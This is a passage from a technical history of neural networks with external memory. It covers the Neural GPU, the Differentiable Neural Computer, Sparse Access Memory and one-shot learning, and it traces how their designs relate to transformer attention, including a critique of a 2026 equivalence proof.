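The hard nonlinearities mattered most. Without them, the network still learned its training examples but did poorly on longer ones, probably because small losses add up, as they do with the forget gate of an LSTM. A gate that can only reach 0.999 leaves less than 2% of a cell's contents after 4,001 steps. Kaiser and Sutskever had already clipped their gates so that they could reach exactly 0 and 1, but they had not clipped the tanh.

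All five networks that Freivalds and Liepins trained did well on 200-bit numbers, so success depended much less on luck. However, their accuracy figures are for individual bits. At 2,000 bits, two of the five networks got more than 99% of the bits right, yet many of the complete answers contained an error. The best network got 19 of 1,024 answers wrong. Some networks made mistakes on short examples from the training set. The test numbers were random, so it is unclear whether the changes made long carries more reliable.

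The new version could also learn decimal multiplication without first training in other bases, if each decimal digit was written as four bits. After training on five-digit numbers, two of the five networks got more than 99% of the output right on 50-digit numbers.

### The Extended Neural GPU

Kaiser and Bengio (2016), in *Can Active Memory Replace Attention?*, tried the Neural GPU on translation, where it mattered that a sentence has many acceptable translations while an arithmetic problem has one right answer. They call a design "active memory" if it changes its whole memory at every step, in contrast to attention, which uses a softmax to focus on a single item. They argued that active memory takes about as much computation as soft attention, since attention has to score every item anyway. Active memory can also work on several places at once. For example, to add two numbers written one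 after the other, a network needs a digit from each, which is difficult with only one attention head.

The original Neural GPU translated very badly from English to French. Kaiser and Bengio traced the problem to the way the network chooses its output words, all at once from the final grid and each independently of the others. If a sentence has two good translations, the network can combine the first half of one with the second half of the other. Making each word depend on the previous one improved the translations, but not enough.

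The Extended Neural GPU adds a decoder, a second stack of gated convolutions that starts from the final grid. For each output word, the decoder updates the whole grid once and then writes the word to an output tape, a second grid of the same shape. Every later update can read this tape, so each word can depend on all the words before it.

Kaiser and Bengio compared it with a GRU network with attention, almost identical to the model of Bahdanau and colleagues and similar in size, at about 120 million weights against 110 million:

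| Model | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Neural GPU | 30.1 | below 5 |
| Neural GPU, each word depends on the last one | 11.8 | below 5 |
| Extended Neural GPU | 3.3 | 29.6 |
| GRU with attention | 3.4 | 26.4 |

The Extended Neural GPU also lost less quality than the attention model on long sentences, which attention was introduced to handle. But its advantage in BLEU is less certain than it looks in the table, because the two perplexities are almost the same and the models searched for their translations differently. The grid has a fixed size, so the Extended Neural GPU needs to know the length of the translation in advance. Kaiser and Bengio tried every length from that of the input to twice that and kept the most probable result, which takes a lot of computation. Using a simple estimate of the length instead lowered BLEU by 0.3. Larger attention models had also scored higher on this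 task. On parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence), the Extended Neural GPU scored 85.1 and an earlier attention model 88.3, although that model had been tuned more.

Kaiser and Bengio concluded that active memory might replace soft attention, since they knew of no task where soft attention was clearly better. They expected hard attention to remain useful for very large memories, where updating every cell would take too much computation. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer cites the Extended Neural GPU as an earlier attempt to reduce step-by-step computation, but the transformer uses soft attention instead of convolutions.

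## The Differentiable Neural Computer and the difficulty of training it, 2016 to 2019

A Neural Turing Machine stores a list in neighbouring slots and steps through them to read it back. That works while the network has one list to store and plenty of room. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, introduced a successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), which was meant to remove three weaknesses of the NTM:

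- Nothing keeps two blocks of stored data from overlapping, so writing one can damage the other.
- The network cannot mark a slot as free, so it cannot reuse memory during a long sequence.
- The order of the stored items is recoverable only if the write head moved from each slot to the next one. If it jumped to another part of the memory, a read head cannot tell what came before or after the jump.

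The DNC keeps the NTM's controller, soft read, erase-and-add write and search by content. It replaces the NTM's shift with a record of which slots are in use and another of the order in which it wrote to them.

### Finding a free slot

Each slot $i$ has a usage $u_t(i)$ between 0 and 1. Writing to a slot raises its usage, and reading from it can lower it again. For each read head $r$, the controller emits a free gate $f^r_t$ between 0 and 1, which says whether the slots that the head has just read are no longer needed. If $w^r_{t-1}$ are the head's previous read weights and $w^w_{t-1}$ the previous write weights, then

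$$\psi_t(i) = \prod_r \left(1 - f^r_t\, w^r_{t-1}(i)\right), \qquad u_t(i) = \left[u_{t-1}(i) + w^w_{t-1}(i) - u_{t-1}(i)\, w^w_{t-1}(i)\right] \psi_t(i)$$

For example, a write with weight 0.8 raises a slot's usage from 0.5 to 0.9. If a head later reads the slot with weight 0.95 and its free gate is 1, the usage falls to 0.045.

To find room for new data, the DNC sorts the slots from least to most used. Call the sorted slots $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ The allocation weights are

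$$a_t(\phi_j) = \left(1 - u_t(\phi_j)\right) \prod_{k<j} u_t(\phi_k)$$

With usages of 1, 0.2 and 0.5, slot 2 gets a weight of 0.8, slot 3 gets 0.1 and slot 1 gets 0. If every slot is full, all the weights are 0, and the controller has to free a slot first. The weights jump when two slots swap places in the sorted order, but Graves and colleagues ignored these jumps when they computed gradients and saw no sign that this affected learning.

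The write head then mixes the allocation weights with $c_t$, the weights from a search by content:

$$w^w_t = g^w_t\left[g^a_t\, a_t + (1 - g^a_t)\, c_t\right]$$

The gate $g^a_t$ controls whether the write goes to a new slot or to an existing one that resembles the query. The gate $g^w_t$ can turn off writing entirely, which protects the memory when there is nothing worth storing.

Graves and colleagues tested whether a DNC would reuse memory slots by giving it only 10 and having it copy ten short lists in turn, 50 vectors in all. The network learned to free each slot as it read the contents and to refill the slots with the next list. Another DNC, trained with 256 slots, worked with other memory sizes without retraining, and a larger memory let it handle more data.

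### Recording the order of writes

The temporal link matrix $L$ has one row and one column for each slot. The entry $L(i, j)$ is close to 1 if the network wrote to slot $i$ straight after slot $j$. To keep it up to date, the DNC also needs a set of precedence weights $p_t$, which show where it wrote last:

$$p_t = \Big(1 - \sum_i w^w_t(i)\Big)\, p_{t-1} + w^w_t$$

$$L_t(i,j) = \left(1 - w^w_t(i) - w^w_t(j)\right) L_{t-1}(i,j) + w^w_t(i)\, p_{t-1}(j)$$

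Both start at zero, and the diagonal of $L$ stays at zero. Suppose a DNC with four slots writes to slot 3, then to slot 1, writes nothing for one step, and then writes to slot 4, each time with a weight of 1.

1. After the write to slot 3, $p$ points to slot 3. There is no earlier write, so $L$ is still empty.
2. The write to slot 1 sets $L(1,3)$ to 1, and $p$ now points to slot 1.
3. During the pause all the write weights are 0, so $p$ and $L$ do not change.
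4. The write to slot 4 sets $L(4,1)$ to 1. $L(1,3)$ stays at 1 because this write touches neither slot 1 nor slot 3.

| | From slot 1 | From slot 2 | From slot 3 | From slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To slot 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| To slot 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To slot 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To slot 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A head that has just read slot 3 can multiply its weights by $L$ to move to slot 1, then multiply by $L$ again to move to slot 4. Multiplying by the transpose of $L$, which swaps its rows and columns, moves the head through the slots in reverse. If the network now overwrites slot 1, the update deletes both of slot 1's old links and adds one from slot 4 to slot 1, so the matrix contains links only for data still in memory.

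Each read head combines the backward weights $b_t$, the content weights $c_t$ and the forward weights $f_t$:

$$w^r_t = \pi_t(1)\, b_t + \pi_t(2)\, c_t + \pi_t(3)\, f_t$$

The three numbers in the read mode $\pi_t$ come from a softmax, so they add up to 1. These mechanisms do not make the DNC harder for the controller to operate. With 20 numbers per slot and one read head, the controller emits 88 control numbers at each step, compared with 92 for an NTM with one read head and one write head.

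### Stories, graphs and blocks

Each DNC was trained on all 20 bAbI question-answering tasks together and read the stories one word at a time. The best of 20 trained networks got 3.8% of the questions wrong and failed two tasks. The best earlier model trained on all tasks together, an End-to-End Memory Network, got 7.5% wrong and failed six. LSTMs did far worse, with an error of 28.0% for the best of the 15 that Rae and colleagues trained. But the 20 DNCs averaged an error of 16.7%, so the best result overstates how well the DNC typically did.

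The next experiments used graphs, which are sets of points joined by labelled connections. The network received a graph as a list of triples in random order, each giving a start point, an end point and the label of the connection. Graves and colleagues trained it on random graphs of gradually increasing size and asked three kinds of question:

- **Traversal:** Starting from a given point and following a given list of connections, which points does one pass through?
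- **Shortest path:** What is the shortest route between two points?
- **Inference:** Which point stands in a given relation to another? Each of 400 relation labels stood for a chain of two to five connections, and the network had to work out the chains from questions and answers alone.

They then tested the trained networks on two specific graphs: a map of the interchange stations in the centre of the London Underground, with 84 connections, and an invented family tree.

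| Test | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Underground, routes of seven steps | 98.8% |
| Underground, shortest paths of four steps | 55.3% |
| Family tree, relations of four steps, such as "maternal great uncle" | 81.8% |

The best LSTM found in an extensive hyperparameter search did not get past the first lesson of traversal, the easiest task. It averaged 37% accuracy after almost two million training examples, while the DNCs reached 98.8% on the last lesson after about one million.

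The Underground test was closer to the training data than it might seem. The network received stations and lines only as numbers, and the training graphs joined random points on a plane to their nearest neighbours, which gives something like a transport map. Restricting the network to connections that actually left its current station also made the shortest-path task easier. Even so, the network had to search a graph it had seen once, and the routes were up to twice as long as in bAbI's path-finding task.

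The weights of the heads show how the DNC followed a route. It stored each triple in its own slot. When the question came, one read head followed the forward links to fetch the instructions in order, while the other searched by content for the current station and line. In one case, the content query contained a station and line but no destination, and it retrieved the full triple, which ended at Tottenham Court Road. Nothing in the training data had assigned these separate jobs to the two kinds of read.

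The last experiment was a puzzle with up to six numbered blocks on a three-by-three board. The network first read up to ten goals, each a list of conditions such as "block 4 is left of block 1". It then received the name of one goal and had to move the blocks to satisfy it. Training used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each condition met. In 20 runs of each model, only the DNC finished the curriculum.

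Graves and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the network's first move from what it had written to memory when it read the goal, often dozens of steps earlier. The classifier was right 89% of the time, against 17% for guessing from how common each move was. They concluded that the network had decided on a plan before it acted. The goal alone probably narrows down the sensible first moves, which could explain part of the 89%.

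### Learning a new character from one example

A writable memory also lets a network take in new facts without changing its weights. *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues, 2016) tested this on Omniglot, a collection of about 1,600 handwritten characters with 20 examples of each. In every trial the network saw 50 images of five characters, and each character had a label drawn at random for that trial. At each step the network received a new image and the correct label of the previous one, and had to predict the new image's label.

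Shuffling the labels prevents the weights from storing which label belongs to which character. When a character first appears, the network can only guess its label. It then stores the image with the correct label in memory and looks it up next time. The network learns this routine by gradient descent over 100,000 trials.

Santoro and colleagues found that the standard NTM head did not work as well here, because the order of the images carries no useful information. They removed the shift and let the network write either to the slot it had just read or to the one it had used least:

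$$w^w_t = \sigma(\alpha)\, w^r_{t-1} + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\right) w^{lu}_{t-1}$$

Here $w^{lu}$ is 1 for the least-used slot and 0 elsewhere, and the sigmoid of a learned number $\alpha$ sets the balance. A slot's usage is a running total of its read and write weights that decays over time. The table shows accuracy on characters that were not in the training data, by how often the character had appeared in the trial:

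| | 1st time | 2nd time | 5th time | 10th time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34.5% | 57.3% | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| LSTM | 24.4% | 49.5% | 63.6% | 62.5% |
| Network with external memory | 36.4% | 82.8% | 94.9% | 98.1% |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The network did better than that even the first time a class appeared, because an image that matched nothing in memory probably belonged to a label not yet used. The human participants could not look back at earlier images or take notes, so the comparison mostly measures working memory.

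These results depended on emptying the memory between trials. When Santoro and colleagues left its contents in place, a network trained on five characters per trial learned much more slowly, although with ten characters it eventually did about as well.

Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) took a simpler approach in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*. Building on research into external memory, they gave the network a small set of labelled examples along with the image to classify, so it did not have to learn what to write to memory. Their network reached 93.8% accuracy on Omniglot, compared with 88.0% for competing approaches, though this test differed from Santoro and colleagues'.

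### What people expected in 2016

A month before the DNC paper, *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* forecast that recurrent networks with added parts would have "an important role to play" in the coming years. Olah and Carter discussed four additions: external memory, attention, a variable number of computing steps per input, and the ability to call functions. They admitted that tasks such as addition were not hard in themselves and that existing methods for generating programs would do them far better, but they were impressed that a neural network could learn such tasks at all.

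The DNC raised hopes further. In *Differentiable neural computers*, their announcement of 12 October 2016, Wayne and Graves hoped it would be a new tool for computer science and a new metaphor for cognitive science. In IEEE Spectrum's *Google's Deep Mind Boosts Memory to Navigate London Underground*, Jay McClelland, a Stanford cognitive scientist who had reviewed the paper, compared the external memory to the address books people used to rely on. The paper anticipated memories with thousands or millions of slots, which could keep acquiring knowledge while the weights stayed fixed, though its own experiments had needed at most 512 slots.

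Of Olah and Carter's four additions, attention became central to the field, but recurrent networks with a writable memory did not, for reasons that were partly visible in 2016.

### Slow steps and expensive slots

Like an NTM, a DNC must take its steps one after another, because what its heads read is part of the controller's next input. Reading the Underground map takes 84 steps, one for each connection, and these cannot run in parallel. A question that needs several hops also needs several steps, so Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers*, gave the network three blank steps before each answer on bAbI.

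Each of these steps also operates on every slot. In the tests of Rae and colleagues, one forward and backward pass through an NTM with a million slots took 12 seconds. The DNC also has a link matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of slots, reaching 4.2 million entries at 2,048 slots. Rae and colleagues could not test a plain DNC beyond that size because their computer ran out of memory.

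Their remedy was Sparse Access Memory (SAM). A read averages only the $K$ slots that best match the query, with $K$ usually 4 or 8:

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w(s_k)\, M(s_k)$$

SAM uses an index of the slots to find approximate best matches without scoring every slot, so the search time grows only with the logarithm of the memory size. Writes follow nearly the same rule as in Santoro and colleagues' network, so they also touch only a few slots. During training, SAM keeps one copy of the memory and a list of the changes at each step, then undoes those changes one by one as the gradient travels backwards. A pass with a million slots took 7 milliseconds. With 64,000 slots, training needed 7.8 megabytes beyond the initial memory, compared with 29 gigabytes for the NTM.

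The drawback is that slots outside the best $K$ get no gradient, so the model cannot learn directly that it should have read one of them. This mattered little, as SAM learned copying about as fast as the dense models, which read every slot, and learned associative recall and sorting faster. It could have two million slots in the physical memory that gave the dense models 64, and it trained on recall sequences of more than 4,000 steps. On recall sequences of 200,000 steps, far longer than any in training, its errors were well below chance but not zero.

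Rae and colleagues built a sparse DNC in the same way. At 2,048 slots it was about 440 times as fast as the ordinary one and used about 240 times less memory. Their bAbI results, from 15 runs of each model, also give a good picture of how much depended on luck:

| Model | Error of the best run | Mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 28.0% | 28.7% | 0.5 |
| NTM | 17.5% | 26.6% | 3.7 |
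| DNC | 5.2% | 12.8% | 4.7 |
| SAM | 4.1% | 11.5% | 5.9 |
| Sparse DNC | 2.9% | 6.4% | 2.5 |

The sparse DNC beat the full DNC on bAbI, even though it had no free gates and no gradients passed through its links. For bAbI at least, much of the DNC's machinery was unnecessary. Graves and colleagues had also described a sparse link matrix, which worked as well as the full one on a copying task.

SAM removed most of the computational overhead of a large memory, but it still had to take its steps one after another, and its results varied as much between runs as the DNC's.

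### Why training was unreliable

The LSTM did consistently poorly on bAbI, whereas the networks with memory did well only in some runs. On path finding the DNC's mean error was 44.9%, with a standard deviation of 29 points, so some runs nearly solved the task while others learned little. Graves and colleagues also found a curriculum essential, except on bAbI. A researcher who tried such a network on a new problem could not easily tell whether a failure came from the design, the settings or bad luck.

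Some of the trouble came from the NTM's unspecified starting contents. Of the seven public implementations that Collier and Beel examined, five filled the memory with random numbers, and in three the gradients sometimes turned into invalid numbers. Collier and Beel compared random contents with two other choices, a tiny constant (0.000001) in every position and starting contents learned by gradient descent:

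| Task | Constant compared with learned contents | Constant compared with random contents |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 3.5 times as fast | Random contents failed in the time allowed |
| Repeat copy | 1.43 times as fast | 1.35 times as fast |
| Associative recall | 1.15 times as fast | 5.3 times as fast |

The most common choice was the slowest on two of the three tasks. Random contents probably mislead the search because an empty slot can happen to resemble the query, whereas slots with identical contents all get the same score. With constant initial contents, the NTM learned almost as fast as a DNC. The DNC was 1.2 times as fast on copying, 1.06 times as fast on repeat copying and no faster on associative recall.

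Csordás and Schmidhuber found three faults in the DNC itself by studying its internal activity. The most serious was in the search by content, which compares the query with everything in a slot, including the part the network wants to retrieve. Suppose the first two numbers of a slot are its key and the last two its value, and the network searches for the key (1, 0) with the query (1, 0, 0, 0). A slot containing (1, 0, 2, 2) has the right key, but its cosine similarity is only 0.33, because the value makes the vector longer. A slot containing (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) has the wrong key but scores 0.6. Csordás and Schmidhuber let the controller emit a mask that hides part of both the query and the slots before the comparison. With the last two numbers hidden, the slot with the right key scores 1 and the other still scores 0.6. The mask can change at every step, so the same part of a slot can be a key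 in one search and a value in the next.

Another problem was that freeing a slot lowered its usage but left its contents in place, so a search could still find data that the network had discarded. In repeat copying, for instance, a network may mark the start of each list with a tag, and after the first list a search for the tag matches the old one and the new one equally well. The fix is to multiply each slot's contents by $\psi_t$, the factor that lowers its usage.

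The links also blurred. Suppose the second write in the example above had put 0.9 of its weight on slot 1 and 0.1 on slot 2. A head that followed the links from slot 3 would have only 0.82 of its weight on slot 4 after two moves, and the blur grows with every move. In trained networks the links became so blurred that the read heads hardly used them and relied on searches instead. Csordás and Schmidhuber added a sharpening step like the NTM's, after which the heads followed the links.

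On a long version of repeat copying, with only 16 slots and up to 14 lists, the ordinary DNC failed and the version with all three repairs solved the task. On bAbI the effects were mixed:

| Version of the DNC | Mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.9% | 5.2 |
| Wiping and sharpening | 15.3% | 3.5 |
| Masking, wiping and sharpening | 11.0% | 3.8 |
| Masking and sharpening | 10.5% | 1.9 |
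| Masking and wiping | 9.5% | 1.6 |

Masking accounts for most of the gain, which fits the success of separate keys and values in Memory Networks. Sharpening helped on copying but slightly hurt on bAbI, where the order of writing matters less. The DNC described in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering* (2018) dropped the links for bAbI. Csordás and Schmidhuber advised tuning sharpening for each task. The repairs therefore made the DNC more reliable but not general-purpose, and every version still got more than half of the basic induction questions wrong.

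### A test on translation

Nearly all of this work used artificial tasks. Collier and Beel (2019), in *Memory-Augmented Neural Networks for Machine Translation*, tried the models on real sentences, with 133,000 training pairs for Vietnamese to English and 600,000 for Romanian to English. They used NTMs and DNCs on their own, and they also added parts of an NTM to an ordinary translation model with attention. The scores are in BLEU, and each memory model in the table has one read head and one write head:

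| Model | Vietnamese to English | Romanian to English |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention (published results) | 23.3 | 29.2 |
| Attention that can also shift like an NTM head | 23.6 | 28.7 |
| Attention plus a writable memory for the decoder | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| NTM alone | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| DNC alone | 23.6 | 27.5 |

The models performed about equally well on Vietnamese, and ordinary attention was best on Romanian. The NTM and the DNC used a single recurrent network that read the sentence in one direction, while the other models had a separate encoder that read it in both directions. So the memory models translated fairly well, but these results gave no reason to prefer them.

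Collier and Beel then examined how the NTM translated a sentence. It used the shift to write each source word to the next slot, and found the words by content as it produced the translation. An attention model does almost the same, except that the NTM had to learn to store the words in order, which is built into an attention model. The NTM's behavior differed only in that, while translating, it also wrote to slots it had just read. Collier and Beel suggested that it was marking words as done to avoid translating them twice.

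The NTM hardly used its shift when reading, although it went through the sentence more or less in order. Collier and Beel concluded that search by content is enough for translation and that a writable memory for the decoder offers no advantage. They thought memory networks might improve by performing several memory operations in sequence within each step, so that each read could use the result of the previous one. The transformer, which had by then succeeded in translation, already stacked its attention layers in this way.

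## How transformer attention relates to the earlier memory models, 2017 to 2026

The transformer also began as a translation model. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) kept the attention of earlier systems and removed the recurrent networks around it. A recurrent network must compute its state at one word before it can compute the next, so it cannot process a sentence's words in parallel, which limits training speed. Attention has no such restriction, because a soft read can take in the whole table at once.

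### The transformer layer

A transformer keeps one vector for each token, with 512 numbers in the base version of 2017. Let these vectors be the rows of a matrix $X$. Three matrices of learned weights turn them into queries, keys and values, and every token then reads from the table:

$$Q = XW_Q, \qquad K = XW_K, \qquad V = XW_V, \qquad \text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

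Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. In this operation, called self-attention, row $t$ of the result is an ordinary soft read whose query comes from token $t$ and whose keys and values come from all the tokens.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the softmax gradients large enough for training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With 64 entries, the standard deviation is 8, so scores of about 8 are common. Two slots with scores of 8 and 0 get weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003, which make the gradient almost zero. After division by 8, the scores are 1 and 0 and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

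The base model has eight heads in each attention step. Each head has its own three matrices and works with 64-number vectors, and another matrix combines the eight results. One soft read can return only one average, whereas eight heads can retrieve different information from different positions. Using a single full-sized head lowered the BLEU score on English-to-German development data from 25.8 to 24.9.

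A layer has two steps. If $x$ is the vector of one token, then

$$x' = \text{LayerNorm}\left(x + \text{attention}\right), \qquad x'' = \text{LayerNorm}\left(x' + W_2 \max(0, W_1 x' + b_1) + b_2\right)$$

LayerNorm rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. The second step is a small feedforward network that processes each token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. A residual connection adds the result of a step to its input.

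The encoder has six such layers. The decoder also has six, each with an extra attention step that reads the encoder's output, much as the decoder of Bahdanau and colleagues did. The decoder's self-attention sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of 0 and stops the model from using the words it has to predict.

The larger of two transformer models trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors and scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation. The best earlier system, which combined several networks, scored 26.4. The smaller base model scored 27.3 after 12 hours of training, with about a seventh of the computation used by Google's earlier LSTM system, which scored 24.6. On parsing, a four-layer transformer scored 91.3, about six points above the Extended Neural GPU.

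### A comparison by parts

Nearly every component of this attention step has a counterpart in a model from 2014 or 2015:

| Part | Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014 | Neural Turing Machine, 2014 | End-to-End Memory Network, 2015 | Transformer, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Decoder's previous state | Vector from the controller | Question vector, updated at each hop | Learned projection of each token |
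| Key | Annotation of a source word | Contents of the slot | Sentence vector from table $A$ | Learned projection of each token |
| Value | Same as the key | Same as the key | Sentence vector from table $C$ | Separate projection of each token |
| Match function | Small network with a tanh layer | Cosine similarity | Dot product | Dot product |
| Scaling | None | Strength $\beta$, new at each step | None | Fixed at $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ |
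| Heads | One | One to eight for reading | One | Eight |
| Residual sum | None | None | Query plus result | Input plus result, then LayerNorm |
| Layers or hops | One read per output word | One round of reads per time step | Up to three on bAbI, seven on text | Six layers in each stack |
| Position information | From the recurrent encoder | Shift from the last slot read | Learned vector for distance from the question | Sines and cosines added to the input |
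| Writing | Encoder fills the table once | Erase and add at every step | Stores each sentence once | New vectors at each layer |

Among the earlier memory models, the End-to-End Memory Network is the closest match to transformer attention. It already has separate keys and values, an unscaled dot product, a softmax, a residual sum and several reads in sequence. Sukhbaatar and colleagues described it as a version of the Bahdanau model with several reads per output. Comparing it with the NTM, they noted that it did not need operations such as sharpening, partly because it always wrote to memory in order.

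Vaswani and colleagues noted that the tanh network and the dot product in theory need similar amounts of computation, but that the dot product is much faster in practice because computers have highly optimised matrix multiplication routines. They added the scaling because the tanh network had done better than an unscaled dot product on long vectors.

### What the transformer added and left out

The End-to-End Memory Network searches its memory only with the question, whereas a transformer searches with every token in every layer. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore needs a million scores per head and layer, and the decoder discards about half of them because they refer to later tokens.

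In a transformer, the stored vectors also change from layer to layer. An End-to-End Memory Network computes its slots from the original sentences at every hop, so one slot never takes in anything from another. In the story about Joe and the milk, the network has to retrieve "Joe leaves the milk" in one hop and "Joe travels to the office" in the next. In a transformer, attention can add Joe's location to the vectors for "Joe leaves the milk", so a single read of the updated vectors can then retrieve the office. Extra layers, like extra hops, helped up to a point. BLEU on the development data was 23.7 with two layers, 25.3 with four, 25.8 with six and 25.5 with eight.

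The third change was parallel training. A recurrent layer needs 1,000 successive steps to process 1,000 tokens, while an attention layer computes all its reads at once. The decoder can also train on every output word at once because the correct earlier words are available, although it still generates new text one token at a time. The arithmetic per layer grows as $n^2 d$ for attention and $n d^2$ for a recurrent network, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ the size of their vectors. With 50 tokens and 512 numbers per vector, attention needs about 1.3 million operations and a recurrent network about 13 million. Beyond 512 tokens, attention does more arithmetic than the recurrent network, but it can still do it in parallel.

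In exchange, the transformer lost three abilities of the NTM. It has no erase operation. A layer can replace a token's vector only by passing a new one to the next layer, and the number of layers is fixed. It has no hidden state that moves from one token to the next, so information about an earlier token can reach a later one only through attention. Its heads do not store the position they last read, so they cannot shift their focus relative to it.

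The position encoding partly makes up for the missing shift. Without it, attention would treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Vaswani and colleagues added a vector of sines and cosines to each input token, with a different frequency $\omega$ for each pair of entries. For position $p$ and any distance $k$,

$$\begin{pmatrix} \sin \omega(p+k) \\ \cos \omega(p+k) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos \omega k & \sin \omega k \\ -\sin \omega k & \cos \omega k \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \sin \omega p \\ \cos \omega p \end{pmatrix}$$

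The matrix depends on the offset $k$ but not on the position $p$. A head can therefore use the same weights to attend one place back from token 10 and from token 100, and Vaswani and colleagues hoped that this would make relative positions easy to learn. In translation, position vectors learned from the data scored nearly the same as these fixed ones, at 25.7 BLEU. The head measures distance from the token it is processing, whereas an NTM head measures it from the slot it last read.

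### What the 2017 paper acknowledges

Citations are better evidence of influence than a resemblance between two designs, but they show only that the authors knew the earlier work. The transformer paper's 40 references include Bahdanau and colleagues' translation model, the End-to-End Memory Network, the Neural GPU and the Extended Neural GPU. They do not include the NTM, the DNC, the original Memory Networks or any paper on fast weights. Vaswani and colleagues cite Graves's handwriting paper for feeding a model's earlier outputs back into it, not for the paper's sliding window.

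"Attention Is All You Need" describes the End-to-End Memory Network as using "a recurrent attention mechanism instead of sequence-aligned recurrence". The network repeats over hops rather than words, and the transformer then also dropped recurrence over words, for translation. The paper also aimed to improve on the Extended Neural GPU and other convolutional networks, in which the number of operations needed to connect two positions grows with the distance between them. Attention connects any two tokens in one step.

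Łukasz Kaiser co-wrote the papers on the Neural GPU, the Extended Neural GPU and the transformer. According to the contribution note in the 2017 transformer paper, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, and Noam Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention and multi-head attention. The note does not give a source for these ideas.

There is good evidence that Bahdanau and colleagues' attention influenced the transformer, and fair evidence that the End-to-End Memory Network and the Neural GPU did. The evidence is at best indirect for the NTM, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues had cited as closely related to their End-to-End Memory Network. Vaswani and colleagues did not cite the NTM, but they may have known of it.

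Bahdanau's recollection supports the view that the main novelty was how the transformer used attention. Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?* quotes him as saying he had not foreseen that attention would become the core operation for building representations. When the transformer paper came out, he "immediately declared to labmates that RNNs are dead", meaning recurrent networks.

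### Is a transformer a Differentiable Neural Computer?

Several later papers claim that attention is mathematically the same as an older memory model. Tang and Xie (2026), in *Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers*, make the strongest claim about the models of 2014 to 2016. They remove the DNC's controller hidden state, erase operation, links and search for free slots. This leaves a controller that adds one row to the memory for each input, and heads that read the rows by content. They state as a theorem that a causal self-attention layer, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, is exactly this reduced DNC.

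The proof contains a mistake. It gives token $t$ the following weight for row $j$, while a transformer uses the weight on the right:

$$\text{Tang and Xie: } \alpha_{tj} \propto \exp\left(\frac{k_t \cdot v_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{Transformer: } \alpha_{tj} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Tang and Xie match the vector $k_t$ against the stored values. They include the query matrix $W_Q$ in their theorem but never use it in the proof. As written, the proof covers only layers in which the keys equal the values and $k_t$ is the query.

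Matching a query against separate keys instead of the values can change which slot gets the most weight. For example, suppose the query is (1, 0), slot 1 has the key (4, 0) and the value (0, 1), and slot 2 has the key (0, 4) and the value (1, 0). Without scaling, a transformer scores the slots 4 and 0, puts 98% of the weight on slot 1 and returns about (0.02, 0.98). Matching the same query against the values gives scores of 0 and 1, puts 73% of the weight on slot 2 and returns about (0.73, 0.27).

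The theorem can be repaired by storing the key and the value side by side in one row and filling the rest of the query with zeros:

$$M(j) = [k_j,\, v_j], \qquad \hat{q}_t = c\,[q_t,\, 0], \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{d_k + d_v}{d_k}}$$

The zeros cancel the value in the dot product. The factor $c$ is needed because Tang and Xie scale by the square root of the row's width, which is now $d_k + d_v$. The score is then

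$$\frac{\hat{q}_t \cdot M(j)}{\sqrt{d_k + d_v}} = \frac{c\; q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k + d_v}} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

which is the transformer's. The read returns an average key followed by an average value, and the output matrix can ignore the first part. With the 64-number keys and values of the base transformer, $c$ is about 1.41. The controller now has to emit three vectors per token, one of them a query. Tang and Xie's separate equation for the decoder's read of the encoder already has different matrices for keys and values, so it needs no repair.

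Even the repaired theorem does not exactly describe a real DNC, which matches by cosine similarity. With cosine similarity, zeros in the query are not enough, so the DNC would also need the mask that Csordás and Schmidhuber added.

Some of the paper's references are also unreliable. It cites the 2014 NTM paper as the source of the DNC, and it lists a 2023 paper by Jeffrey Elman and a 2021 paper by Roger Schank and Robert Abelson. The cognitive scientists Elman and Abelson died in 2018 and 2005. The proof does not depend on these references, but they are not reliable evidence that others had reached the same result.

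Tang and Xie derived the equivalence by removing nearly everything that distinguished the DNC from a plain soft read, and most of what is left also describes the attention of Bahdanau and colleagues. The result identifies what transformers and DNCs share, but it gives no reason to expect a transformer to free slots or follow links. Tang and Xie list these among the abilities that transformers lack.

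### Linear attention and fast weights

The equivalence between attention and fast weights is exact if one first removes the softmax. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber gave the proof in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), and credited Ba and colleagues with an earlier version of the link in 2016. Without the softmax and the scaling, the read for token $t$ is the same sum that a fast weight memory returns:

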